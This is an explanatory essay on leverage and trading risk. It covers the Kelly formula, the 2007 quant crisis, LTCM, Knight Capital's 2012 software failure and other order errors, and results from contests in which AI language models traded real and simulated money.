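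*A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) describes a simulation of 1,000 gamblers who start with $1,000 and make 700 bets each. The bets return an average of $1.14 per dollar staked, a far bigger edge than Medallion's. Nobody borrows, and the gamblers know their exact edge, which no trader does. Those who used the Kelly formula ended with a median of about $17,000, and 166 had more than $100,000, but 130 failed to make a profit and the unluckiest had $18 left. Those who bet half as much ended with a median of about $8,000, but only 46 failed to make a profit and the unluckiest had $145.

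The formula for *g* assumes that prices move smoothly, so the trader can adjust the position as they change. On 19 October 1987 the S&P 500 fell by more than 20% in a day. At Thorp's figure of 23%, the trader with a position of 2.5 times capital would have lost 57.5% of the account. The remaining $4,250 would have backed shares worth $19,250, raising leverage to 4.5. To get back to 2.5, the trader would have had to sell 45% of the shares immediately after the crash.

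A bigger edge makes this problem worse, because it justifies more borrowing. For the AI with an edge of 0.5% a day in a share with a daily standard deviation of 2%, the formula gives a position of 12.5 times its capital. An 8% fall in one day would wipe out the account, and shares sometimes fall that far when a company announces bad results. Even if its forecasts are as good as it thinks, the AI has to borrow much less than the formula implies.

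### A strategy that needed more and more borrowing

Hedge funds that choose shares with statistical models, often called quant funds, had good reason to think they had controlled their risks. Many were market-neutral and held hundreds of shares. In the second week of August 2007, several of the most successful ones suddenly lost more than they ever had, although the overall stock market was fairly calm for the first two days of losses.

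Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' records, so in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2007) they simulated a simple strategy that might behave similarly. Each day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and shorts those that did better, with equal amounts on each side. A share that trailed the average by 3% gets three times as large a position as one that trailed by 1%.

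The strategy makes money if yesterday's moves partly reverse. They often do, since some shares fall only because a seller needs cash quickly, as when the pension fund pushed a price from $100 to $97. Whoever buys from such a seller does a dealer's job and gets paid for it. The strategy loses money if the shares that fell yesterday keep falling, either because the sellers knew something the buyers didn't or because they haven't finished selling.

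| Year | Average daily return | Leverage needed to match 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.38% | – |
| 1998 | 0.57% | 2.0 to 1 |
| 2000 | 0.44% | 2.6 to 1 |
| 2004 | 0.37% | 3.0 to 1 |
| 2006 | 0.15% | 7.8 to 1 |
| 2007, to August | 0.13% | 9.0 to 1 |

The 1995 return of 1.38% a day leaves out trading costs, which would have been very high for a strategy that adjusted positions in nearly 5,000 shares every day, so nobody earned that much. The decline in returns is more informative than their level. Khandani and Lo attribute it to more competition, better technology, calmer markets and the growth of funds that traded in similar ways. By the start of 2007, the share-trading hedge funds in one database managed more than $160 billion.

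The leverage figures add the long and short positions together. At 2 to 1, a fund with $100 holds $100 of shares long and $100 short. At 9 to 1, it holds $450 on each side, and its gains and losses are 4.5 times as large. By 2007, funds would have needed leverage of about 9 to 1 to give clients the same returns as in 1998.

The Kelly formula, by contrast, calls for a smaller position when the edge shrinks, if the swings stay the same. The test strategy's swings did shrink, from a standard deviation of 0.84% a day in 1998 to 0.52% in 2006. Even allowing for that, the ideal position fell by about a third, while the borrowing needed to match the old returns almost quadrupled.

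The smaller swings were also a poor guide to the danger. Funds that buy what has fallen and short what has risen dampen price movements, so their trading may have helped calm the market. That calm made their strategies look safe enough to justify more borrowing, but it would last only as long as the funds could keep trading. Using the 2006 figures, before costs, the Kelly formula gives a position about 55 times as large as the basic one. With that much leverage, a loss of less than 2% would have emptied the account.

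### Four days in August

Khandani and Lo calculated the week's losses assuming leverage of 8 to 1, the level suggested by the 2006 return. The last column of the table shows how the value of $100 invested at Monday's close changed.

| August 2007 | S&P 500 | Test strategy | At 8 to 1 | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | +0.62% | −1.16% | −4.64% | $95 |
| Wednesday 8 | +1.44% | −2.83% | −11.33% | $85 |
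| Thursday 9 | −2.95% | −2.86% | −11.43% | $75 |
| Friday 10 | +0.04% | +5.92% | +23.67% | $93 |

The three daily losses add up to about 27%, or 25% if the fund shrinks its positions as its capital shrinks. A fund that kept its leverage at 8 to 1 throughout got most of the money back on Friday and ended with $93. A fund that closed half its positions on Thursday evening ended with $84, and one that closed all of them ended with $75.

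The losses that newspapers reported at the time were of a similar size.

| Fund | Reported loss | Period |
|---|---|---|
| A key fund at Renaissance | 8.7% | August, to about the 9th |
| Highbridge Statistical Opportunities | 18% | August, to the 8th |
| Tykhe Capital's largest fund | About 20% | August, to about the 9th |
| Goldman Sachs Global Equity Opportunities | More than 30% | One week |

Goldman's chief financial officer, David Viniar, said the firm had seen moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. If returns followed a bell curve, nobody would expect even one such day in the history of the universe. The sensible conclusion is that the risk model was wrong. It relied on past price data, which contained no week in which many funds with the same positions tried to get out at once.

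### How one fund's sale becomes everyone's loss

Khandani and Lo think the losses began when one or more firms had to sell large quant portfolios quickly. American mortgages were going bad that summer, and some firms that had lost money on them also owned portfolios of shares. Shares are much easier to sell than mortgage investments, so a firm that needed cash quickly would sell its shares. The reason for the sale would then have had nothing to do with the shares or the strategy that picked them.

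Suppose a fund with $100 million of capital holds $400 million of shares long and $400 million short. Another fund with the same positions has to close them. Its selling pushes the first fund's long positions down by 2%, and its buying pushes the short positions up by 2%. The first fund loses $8 million on each side, which leaves it with $84 million of capital. Its positions still add up to $800 million, so its leverage has risen from 8 to about 9.5.

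If its lenders or its own rules limit leverage to 8, the fund has to shrink its positions to $672 million, so it sells $56 million of the shares it owns and buys back $72 million of those it shorted. These trades move the same prices further in the same direction, and a third fund reaches its limit, even though none of the three has learned anything bad about any company.

Each fund acts sensibly on its own. A manager who has lost 16% in two days doesn't know whether the selling is about to end, and a lender who waits may not be repaid. But when the funds all cut their risk at the same time, they cause the losses they are trying to avoid. The selling stops when the funds have finished or when somebody with spare money notices that prices have moved for no good reason. Prices then recover, and the funds that sold the most gain the least from the recovery.

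Khandani and Lo use an imaginary strategy to show that losses from crowding have little to do with how good a strategy is. Every American share has an identification number. Suppose several large funds buy the shares with odd numbers and short those with even numbers. If one fund has to close its positions quickly, the others lose money, just as they would if they had all chosen the same shares with great skill.

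Real quant funds held similar shares because they had studied the same historical data, found the same patterns and often used the same commercial software to measure risk. Researchers call this crowding. A fund could own shares in hundreds of unrelated companies without being able to see that the same other funds owned them too.

### How strong the evidence is

The pattern of prices supports this account. Bad news about companies would have lowered their prices for longer than three days, but the test strategy recovered most of its losses on the fourth. The differences between companies of different sizes also fit. Over the three days, the strategy lost 9.3% in a group of small-to-medium companies but only 3.5% in the largest tenth, and it gained 2.5% in the smallest tenth. Large funds tend to avoid the smallest companies because their shares are hard to trade, and the largest because they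 offer this strategy little profit.

Khandani and Lo nevertheless called their hypotheses tentative. They didn't know who sold first or how much any particular fund had borrowed. They also couldn't rule out that several managers had reduced their risk voluntarily, without realising how many others held the same shares. The test strategy is a single, simple one that leaves out most of what a real fund does.

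In a second paper with the same main title, Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of about 805 million trades from July to September 2007. They built portfolios based on five well-known patterns, for example by buying shares that were cheap compared with the company's accounting value and shorting expensive ones. From late July onwards, the shares ranked most and least attractive under these patterns changed hands unusually often, as would be expected if funds were closing positions based on them. Funds therefore probably began closing these positions weeks before the worst losses.

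In the same records, Khandani and Lo also found signs of a brief wave of selling on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 am, and a longer one on 6 August, from the market's opening until about 1 pm. The second wave seems to have been strongest in financial companies' shares.

Khandani and Lo simulated a very fast dealer to find out why the losses became so much worse on 8 August. Every five minutes, it bought the tenth of shares that had just fallen most and shorted the tenth that had just risen most. In late July this typically earned about 0.05% per five-minute period. It began to lose money on 6 August, and on 8 August it lost 0.19% per period. Khandani and Lo suspect that some hedge funds trading this way stopped, since unlike official market-makers they had no duty to continue. With fewer firms willing to buy, each forced sale moved prices further.

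Trading had become much more expensive by then. They estimate that a $5,000 trade on 26 July moved a share's price as much as a trade of about $353,000 had on 2 July. The exact ratio depends heavily on their assumed formula for price impact, but the estimate suggests that a fund that measured its trading costs in June would have badly underestimated the cost of getting out in August.

The second paper is still indirect evidence, since trading records don't identify the funds or their reasons for selling. But it makes the forced-sale explanation more convincing, because unusual trading and unusual losses appeared in the same kinds of shares. In 2007 Khandani and Lo wrote that some professionals already knew what had happened, but a year later they thought that even those directly involved may not have fully understood the market around them.

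That is bad news for a newcomer that hopes to avoid such a crisis by thinking harder. The people at these funds were experts in this kind of trading, but they lacked information about other firms' positions and loans. A capable AI might notice in July that certain shares were trading unusually heavily. But before the losses made the answer obvious, it would have to decide whether that meant forced selling, new information or nothing much.

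Anyone with spare cash could profit from the crisis, but the same trade could ruin a trader who had borrowed heavily. A version of the test strategy that took positions based on the price moves of 8 August lost 4% on its first day but was 8.2% ahead after five days, without extra borrowing. With leverage of 8 to 1, the first-day loss would have been 16%, which many lenders would not have tolerated.

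### Being right and going bankrupt

Traders can be forced out of a good position even if they haven't borrowed. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explained in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997) that professional traders mostly use other people's money, and that clients judge them by their results. As a result, traders can have the least money when prices are most wrong.

Suppose a fund invests $10 million of its clients' money in shares that cost $80 and are worth $100. Other investors panic and the price falls to $60. The fund now has $7.5 million, and the shares are a better bargain, since a rise to $100 would now earn 67% instead of 25%. A manager with fresh money would buy more. But the clients see only a 25% loss. If they withdraw one dollar for every dollar lost, the fund has to sell $2.5 million of shares at $60, which pushes the price down further. If the price reaches $100 a month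 later, the clients will have made only about $800,000, instead of the $2.5 million they would have made by leaving their money in.

A sensible manager knows that clients may withdraw their money after a loss and therefore buys less, so prices can stay wrong even when skilled traders have noticed the mistake. This depends on how clients behave, and some hedge funds protect themselves by making clients agree not to withdraw for months or years. Lenders can do the same damage by demanding repayment after a loss, so an AI without clients still faces this risk if it borrows.

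The best-known example is Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose partners included Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who shared the Nobel prize in economics in 1997. It looked for pairs of similar bonds with different prices, bought the cheaper one and shorted the more expensive one. The price differences were tiny, so the fund borrowed more than $25 for each dollar of its own to make the trades worthwhile.

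In August 1998 Russia defaulted on some of its debt. Frightened investors everywhere wanted the safest and most easily traded bonds, which were the ones the fund had shorted. The price differences it had expected to shrink grew instead. The fund lost about $550 million on 21 August alone, and by late September it had lost most of its capital. Other firms held similar positions, and their selling made the losses worse. A group of banks put in about $3.6 billion to prevent a sudden collapse, and got their money back over the following year or so as they closed the positions.

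Many of the trades therefore recovered, but too late for the fund's original owners. This doesn't prove that all of its judgements were sound, and the rescue may have helped prices to recover. But the fund failed because of its debt, not for lack of intelligence or specialised knowledge. It had borrowed so much that it needed prices to correct before its capital ran out, and it had no way to make them do so.

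Khandani and Lo's test strategy came through the 1998 crisis almost unharmed. Trouble in the bond market had little effect on funds that traded shares that year, but in 2007 mortgage trouble seems to have reached them within weeks. Khandani and Lo suggest that by then more firms owned both kinds of investment, more money was following similar share strategies, and those strategies used more leverage. An investor who checked in 2006 how market-neutral share funds had behaved in the last big crisis would have been reassured.

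Quant funds had similar trouble in the summer of 2025, when many lost money for weeks as shares that hedge funds had heavily shorted rose in price. The losses were smaller than in August 2007 and came much more slowly. Crowding is a plausible explanation, because a fund that buys back shares it has shorted pushes up the price for every other fund that has shorted them. But ordinary investors' enthusiasm for risky companies could have had much the same effect, and it is hard to tell from outside how much each contributed.

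### Why traders keep borrowing too much

Anyone who had read about 1998 could have known in 2007 that heavy borrowing was dangerous. A fund can make itself safer by borrowing less, but it cannot make the whole market safe. Khandani and Lo point out that a fund that borrows less than its rivals will have lower returns in good years and may lose clients to them. All the funds might be safer if they agreed to borrow less, but each could then gain by breaking the agreement.

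An AI with no clients would escape this pressure, but it would still have a reason to borrow if it wanted to get rich quickly. Suppose it has $10,000 and an excess return of 10% a year with a standard deviation of 20%. At the full Kelly position, and with a risk-free rate of 4%, the account grows by about 16.5% a year and takes about 45 years to reach $10 million. Borrowing more would slow that growth, so leverage can't make an AI with an ordinary edge rich quickly. An AI with a much larger edge could grow its account much faster, but it would lose most of that growth if it overestimated the edge by a factor of two and borrowed accordingly. Some AI models given trading accounts have used very high leverage.

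Crowding could also be worse among AIs than among people. The quant funds of 2007 had different staff and software but still ended up with similar positions. Copies of one model would have the same training and might well react to the same news with the same trade. If a thousand copies each managed a modest account, none of them would look large enough to move the market, but together they could hold a position too big to sell quickly. They could avoid this by sharing information about their positions, which rival funds cannot easily do, but they still wouldn't know what other traders held.

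## How a software error destroyed Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American broker and dealer, caused its own losses, unlike the quant funds that were hurt in August 2007 by other funds' forced selling. On the morning of 1 August 2012, a software error made its computers buy and sell billions of dollars of shares by mistake for 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million.

Knight knew markets well. In 2011 and 2012 it handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares, for its customers and for itself. The most detailed public account of its failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings, so no court tested them.

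### The count that stopped working

Knight sent many of its orders to the market through a program called a router. The router took a customer's order and sent smaller orders to exchanges until the customer had all the shares. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares and the router bought 100 at a time, it had to count the shares as it bought them in order to stop after the tenth purchase.

One of the router's functions, Power Peg, originally counted the shares it had bought so that it would stop once an order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the count to an earlier point in the code, so Power Peg, if switched on, would have kept sending orders however many shares it had already bought. Nobody noticed because Knight didn't retest Power Peg after the change.

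In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was about to start a new programme for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote code to take part. Knight intended this code to replace Power Peg, and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on. Setting the flag to "yes" would now start the new function on a server with the new code, but would still start Power Peg on a server with the old code.

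Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work, and nobody checked it.

On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth received 212 small customer orders with the flag set to "yes" and began sending orders continuously. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers already had their shares, but that information never reached the router.

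The 212 orders led to more than 4 million trades involving 397 million shares in 154 companies. When Knight stopped the orders, it had a long position of about $3.5 billion in 80 companies and a short position of about $3.15 billion in the other 74.

These positions almost balanced, so a 1% move in the whole market would have cost Knight only about $3.5 million. Knight lost money mainly because its own trading moved prices against it. In 37 of the companies, it did more than half of the trading during those 45 minutes, and the price moved by more than 10%. Suppose Knight's buying pushes a share from $100 to $110, and it pays $105 on average. If the price goes back to $100 once the buying stops, Knight has lost nearly 5% before it has sold anything, and its selling may push the price lower. The final loss was about 7% of the two positions combined.

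According to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), the losses brought the firm close to bankruptcy. Within a year it had merged with a rival, GETCO.

### The warnings and the failed repair

Knight had a chance to find the mistake before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that named the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. The wording might also have sounded harmless to anyone who remembered that Knight had stopped using Power Peg nine years earlier.

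Senior staff saw large positions building up as soon as the market opened, but they couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from because the account held trades from several sources. The monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit or raise an alarm when the account exceeded it, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

Knight had no written procedure for such an emergency. Its technicians tried to find the fault while the router was still sending orders. At one point they undid the latest change, often a sensible first response, by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This switched on Power Peg on those servers too, and the losses grew faster.

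Knight would have lost much less money if it had disconnected the router before looking for the cause. An unnecessary shutdown would have annoyed customers and lost some business, but every ten minutes of delay cost about $100 million on average.

### What the market access rule required

The SEC had adopted a rule to prevent this kind of accident in November 2010. The market access rule applies to brokers and dealers that can send orders directly to exchanges. It requires them to have controls reasonably designed to block any order that would take a customer, or the firm itself, past a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also block orders with an obviously wrong price or size, and orders that look like duplicates. Each firm must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

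Knight had limits, but they weren't automatically linked to the router. The account that took on the positions on 1 August had a limit of $2 million, which Knight passed in about one second at that morning's average pace. If the router had stopped there, and Knight had lost the same 7%, the error would have cost about $140,000. Even an automatic limit of $100 million would have stopped the orders in about 41 seconds and kept the loss to around $7 million.

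In its first case under the rule, the SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million. It found that when Knight reviewed its controls, it had mostly listed them and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router itself failed. Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks quoted prices based on test data left over from a weekend exercise. It fixed that problem without considering whether other systems could also send wrong orders.

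The finance professor Varma, in *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, thinks the biggest mistake was failing to retest Power Peg in 2005, and that missing a server was perhaps the least serious. This seems right, since any firm that installs software often enough will eventually miss a server. Varma also objects to the SEC's complaint that the router lacked its own checks, arguing that code which receives orders only from other code doesn't need to check them again, just as a program doesn't ask for a password at every step. This is less convincing, because the earlier checks had correctly approved 212 sensible orders and the fault arose later, inside the router, where only a check on the router's output could have caught it.

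### What Knight didn't know

Knight didn't know that Power Peg was still on its system, that Power Peg's count no longer worked, or that one server differed from the other seven. Anyone at the firm could have discovered these facts with a fairly simple test. But the facts had nothing to do with what shares were worth, who was on the other side of Knight's trades, or what other firms held. They were no help in making money, so a trader looking for profits had little reason to look for them.

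Knight's expertise didn't protect it, and its role in the market made the error far more expensive. It could send orders straight to exchanges, with no other broker to refuse them, and build up billions of dollars of positions before it had to pay for them.

An AI could quickly do some of the missing checks, such as comparing the code on eight servers or reading 97 emails. But it would have to think of comparing the code, and it would need access to the emails and a reason to take them seriously. Knight's reviewers could check the controls on their list, but the list left out the failure that mattered. An AI that writes its own trading software could overlook a failure in the same way, and is safer if a separate program, which the trading software can't override, limits what it can buy.

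### Later errors at Citigroup and Bithumb

Two later errors were much larger on paper but cost much less.

| | Knight, 2012 | Citigroup, 2022 | Bithumb, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the firm meant to do | Fill 212 small orders | Sell $58 million of shares | Pay about $400 in prizes |
| What it entered or set off by mistake | Millions of orders | $444 billion of sales | 620,000 bitcoins, worth about $40 billion |
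| What reached other traders | $6.65 billion of positions | $1.4 billion of sales | 1,788 bitcoins |
| Reported cost | Over $460 million | $48 million | About $1.6 million in compensation |

The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority describes how, on 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business typed 58 million into the box for units of a share index, which cost about $7,684 each, instead of the box for dollars. The trader checked the order's size against a single figure, which the system calculated by multiplying the units by the index price. The price feed was down that morning, so the system used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see.

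A window then listed 711 warnings, only 18 of them visible without scrolling, and the trader overrode all those the system allowed. Blocks that traders could not override cancelled $248 billion of the order, and other checks stopped another $7 billion. A selling program scheduled the remaining $189 billion for sale over the day, but further limits suspended most of it as the selling began. The trader noticed the problem after about 11 minutes and cancelled the rest three minutes later.

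Citigroup's controls therefore worked much better than Knight's, though not well. People ignored or missed warnings at both firms, but Citigroup's automatic limits stopped nearly all of its order. A major index of European shares still fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup's New York desk had had a limit on the total value of such an order since 2013, but nobody had installed one in London, where it would have cancelled the whole order. The Bank of England put the combined British fines at £61.6 million, more than Citigroup had lost on the trades.

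On 6 February 2026, an employee paying out prizes at Bithumb, a South Korean cryptocurrency exchange, entered the amounts in bitcoin instead of Korean won. Financial News' *‘60 Trillion Won Ghost Coin Scandal’ Exposes Lax Oversight by Financial Regulators* (2026) reports that the exchange credited customers with about 15 times as many bitcoins as it owned. Several people were supposed to approve payments, but Bithumb had left that step out during a system upgrade. It compared customer accounts with its actual holdings only once a day. Like Knight, Bithumb had ignored smaller warnings. The newspaper Kyunghyang Shimbun reported two earlier mistaken payouts.

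These controls were arguably worse than Knight's, but the error cost far less because nearly all the bitcoins existed only as entries in Bithumb's own records, which it could delete. Knight had bought real shares from other people, who had no obligation to take them back. Bithumb's customers did sell some of the bitcoins, which made the price on the exchange fall sharply. Lee (2026) reports in *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation* that the exchange compensated the users affected by this. It also had to replace the bitcoins it couldn't recover, so its total cost was probably higher than the compensation.

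An inspection after the error found that three of South Korea's five main exchanges checked their records only once a day. The Financial Services Commission's *Real-Time Balance Reconciliation and Enhanced Internal Control Required for Virtual Asset Exchanges* (2026) announced that exchanges would have to check every five minutes and automatically stop trading if they found a large mismatch. Even a check every five minutes would have been slow for Knight, which lost about $50 million in that time.

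Share-trading firms still have such problems too. Jakubowski (2026) reports in *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks* that the British regulator told banks in November 2026 to strengthen their controls after finding failures that had led to unintended trading positions.

### Whether a small trader could lose money this way

Someone who trades $10,000 through a broker, without borrowing or shorting, can't lose more than $10,000. If a faulty program keeps buying, the broker refuses its orders once the money runs out. The trader then owns $10,000 of unwanted shares, which may cost very little to sell. The market access rule also requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to set limits for each customer.

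A program that repeatedly buys and sells can do more harm. If each round trip costs 0.1%, a thousand of them use up about 63% of the account, assuming the broker lets the program reuse the money immediately. The trader would owe nothing, but with leverage or short positions, a faulty program can lose more than the account contains.

Fortune (2023) reported that a processing error at the broker Robinhood in December 2022 led it to sell shares short in the health-care company Cosmos Health. Robinhood lost $57 million because the price rose while it was buying the shares back.

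An AI that couldn't get a brokerage account could hold and trade cryptocurrency directly, but no other firm would then limit its orders or correct its mistakes. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) describes an AI trading bot that sent someone $250,000 instead of a small tip, and warns that users are responsible for such losses. IBTimes UK's *Ethereum Trading Bot Error Sends $300k to Wrong Wallet* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a bug made another trading bot send nearly $300,000 of the cryptocurrency ether to a stranger. The bot's operator posted a public message asking for most of the money back.

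## What AI systems have earned and lost by trading

Besides those bots' accidental losses, AI systems have lost a lot of money on deliberate trades in several public contests since 2025. The American start-up Nof1 runs the best known, Alpha Arena. In its first season, from 18 October to 3 November 2025, Nof1 gave six general-purpose models $10,000 of real money each to trade cryptocurrency.

Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) reports that the models traded perpetual futures, contracts that follow a cryptocurrency's price and never expire, and could use leverage of up to 20 to 1. They all got the same instructions and market data, and nobody intervened.

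Four of the six models lost heavily, but the published figures differ. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* gives each model's profit or loss. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives final balances from a list that Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, shared.

| Model | Final balance, from Protos | Final balance, from ForkLog |
|---|---|---|
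| Qwen3 Max | $12,232 | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6,919 | $5,799 |
| Grok 4 | $5,469 | $4,208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $4,329 | $5,445 |
| GPT-5 | $3,733 | $4,126 |
| All six | $43,171 | $42,298 |

The two lists agree on the winners. If Grok's and Gemini's names were swapped in one of them, those two models' balances also match to within about $120. Claude's and GPT-5's balances differ, perhaps because one list dates from before the models had closed their last positions. The Protos figures are probably the final ones, because Sina gave the same results a year later and ForkLog noted that the contest's website didn't match the founder's list. Either way, the six models together lost 28–30% of their money.

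The contest's end date mattered more. On 27 October, Qwen and DeepSeek had both doubled their money, but a week later they had lost most of the gain. Establishing skill (a *t* of 2) in two weeks requires a Sharpe ratio of about 10. The losses don't prove a lack of skill either, since at high leverage a trader with no edge can easily lose half an account in two weeks through bad luck.

Gemini made 238 trades and paid $1,331 in fees, nearly a quarter of what it lost. Qwen made only 43 trades but paid $1,654, so its average trade was probably about seven times as large.

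Azhang said he made the test hard on purpose. The models got only numbers, which language models handle poorly, and no news. They were therefore looking for patterns in past prices and orders, which yield little or no profit even in a weakly efficient market.

### More contests with real money

Nof1 held its next contests from 20 November to early December 2025, using tokens that follow the prices of American technology stocks. Eight models each started all four contests with $10,000. One contest had no special conditions, one enforced strict limits on losses, one showed the models how their rivals were doing, and one allowed more leverage. According to a Bloomberg article on ThinkAdvisor, the models lost about a third of the $320,000, and only 6 of the 32 results were profitable. Grok 4.20 did best, gaining 35% in the contest where it could see its rivals' results and 12% over all four.

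If each result were a coin toss, the chance of six or fewer profits out of 32 would be about 1 in 3,700. The real chance is much higher, because the models traded the same few assets in the same two weeks and tended to make or lose money together.

Models have also lost money without leverage. On the American exchange Kalshi, people trade contracts that pay $1 if a given event happens. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade there from 12 January to 9 March 2026. The models could search the web but could not borrow or put more than 15% of an account into one market. All six lost between 16% and 31% of their money.

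The same models lost an average of only 1.1% on Polymarket, a rival exchange, though they traded there for just the last month. They could search all of Polymarket for bets, while on Kalshi they had to choose from a fixed list. One version of Grok was right on 71% of its settled Polymarket contracts, the best rate in the study. A trader can still lose money at that rate, since someone who pays 80 cents each for contracts that win 71% of the time loses an average of 9 cents per contract.

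The largest test by number of accounts was DX Terminal Pro, in which 3,505 users funded AI agents with real cryptocurrency. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, who also built the platform, report in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) that 16.2% of the accounts were in profit at the end of the three weeks. The median account kept 49% of its value. Users together withdrew 92% of what they had deposited, so the typical account lost a much larger share of its money than users did overall.

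The platform was an unusually hard place to make money. The agents traded twelve memecoins, which are cryptocurrencies whose value rests on little more than jokes and enthusiasm, and paid a fee of 2.3% on every purchase or sale. At that rate, any trader, human or AI, who bought and sold with the whole account 15 times would have lost half of it to fees.

### The faults that kept recurring

Many models traded too much. In the contest where Grok 4.20 did best, it made 158 trades, while Qwen made 1,418 with the same instructions. If each of Qwen's trades had used a tenth of its account and cost 0.05% of the amount traded, the costs would have taken about 7% of the account in two weeks. Qwen had won the first season by trading rarely, so the model family did not always trade cautiously.

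The models also made opposite decisions from the same instructions. Azhang told Bloomberg that Claude mostly bet on rising prices, Gemini readily bet on falling ones, and Qwen readily used high leverage. When one model buys an asset and another shorts it for the same period, at most one of them can profit, so their choices must have come partly from their own tendencies rather than the data. Nof1 also found that small changes in the wording of the instructions could greatly change how often a model traded and which way it bet.

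Barton and colleagues followed a second group of agents, which traded mostly simulated money at live prices, from June to August 2026. These agents typically chose leverage of 5 to 1 whether an asset's price was calm or volatile. As a result, the exchange's rules forced them out of 4.3% of their positions in the most volatile sixth of cases, compared with 0.7% in the calmest sixth. Some agents calculated in advance how far the price could move before they would be forced out, but still chose positions of the same size.

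The agents' choices also depended on what the screen showed them. It listed the three assets that had risen most, and the agents chose the third 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which wasn't listed. A person might make the same mistake, but a trader with a real reason for each purchase wouldn't.

DX Terminal Pro also showed that copies of one model can crowd into the same trade. All its agents ran on the same version of Qwen. On 1 March, more than two-fifths of the active accounts (1,544 of 3,454) bought the same memecoin within an hour, even though users had chosen different settings.

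The second group did worse than people trading on the same exchange. In one week, 15% of the agents were in profit, compared with 53% of the human accounts. This may overstate the gap, because the human accounts came from the exchange's leaderboard. Even without fees, the agents would have lost $148,000 by late July.

### Two tests at live prices

The University of Hong Kong's business school tested ten models from April 2026, with $100,000 each to trade currencies, an American share index and precious metals. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* describes the prices as live but doesn't say that the money was real. After six weeks, Qwen was up 9.9% and DeepSeek was down 15.1%. GPT and GLM roughly broke even, while Claude and MiniMax had substantial losses. (The announcement names Qwen as the winner in one place and Kimi in another.)

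DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini each made more than 1,000 trades, while the three most profitable models made between 500 and 800. But Grok made only about 200 and wasn't among the top three, so trading less wasn't enough to win. The rankings had changed since Alpha Arena's first season, when an earlier DeepSeek model came second.

Agent Market Arena seems to give a more favourable result. In *When Agents Trade*, Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran four kinds of trading agent on five models in August and September 2025. The agents made one decision a day about Tesla, the drug company BioMarin, bitcoin and ether, using simulated money at live prices. Qian and colleagues conclude that such agents can consistently beat buying and holding.

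Their figures don't support this.

| | Tesla | BioMarin | Bitcoin | Ether | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | +46.9% | −6.9% | +0.7% | +18.6% | +14.8% |
| InvestorAgent with GPT-4.1 | +40.8% | +3.8% | −3.3% | +1.4% | +10.7% |
| TradeAgent with Gemini 2.0 Flash | +21.9% | −0.3% | +5.0% | +9.8% | +9.1% |
| HedgeFundAgent with any model | −29.2% | +23.7% | −9.1% | +39.7% | +6.3% |

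No combination of agent and model beat putting a quarter of the money into each asset and holding it. Some agents did better than holding on a single asset, and InvestorAgent's results for Tesla were slightly less volatile than the share itself. But with twenty combinations and four assets, some were bound to do well by chance. HedgeFundAgent got exactly the same returns with all five models, so the choice of model can't have affected its trades.

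### Look-ahead bias

Longer tests would give better evidence, and a backtest can cover years of trading in an afternoon. But backtests of language models can be badly misleading because of look-ahead bias, the use of information that nobody had at the time. If a model is asked in 2026 how it would have traded in March 2020, its training data already includes the crash in share prices and the recovery that followed.

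Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested how much GPT-5.6 Luna remembered by asking it, without providing any data, how individual American shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. The model got the direction right 75% of the time, while always guessing the more common direction would have scored 53%. For periods after its training data ended, its ranking of the shares was no longer clearly better than chance.

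The bias can also come from matching news and prices by date without checking the time. Suppose a company announces good results at 4:05 pm, five minutes after the market closes. A backtest with this mistake can buy at the 4 pm price, before the news came out. Wang tested a rule that bought after good news about profits and shorted after bad news. With the mistake, the rule seemed to earn 0.32% per trade, enough to more than double an account in a year of daily trading. When it traded at the first opening price after each headline, it lost 0.07% per trade.

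Telling a model to ignore what it remembers isn't reliable. One alternative is to use only data from after its training, but for a new model that is a few months of data at most. Another is to disguise the data.

### Chinese shares with the names removed

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, replaced the names of 300 large Chinese companies with labels such as "asset_0006" and the dates with day numbers. Ten models, starting with a million yuan, then traded the shares in a simulation covering January 2024 to April 2026. They could look up prices and figures calculated from them, but not news or company accounts.

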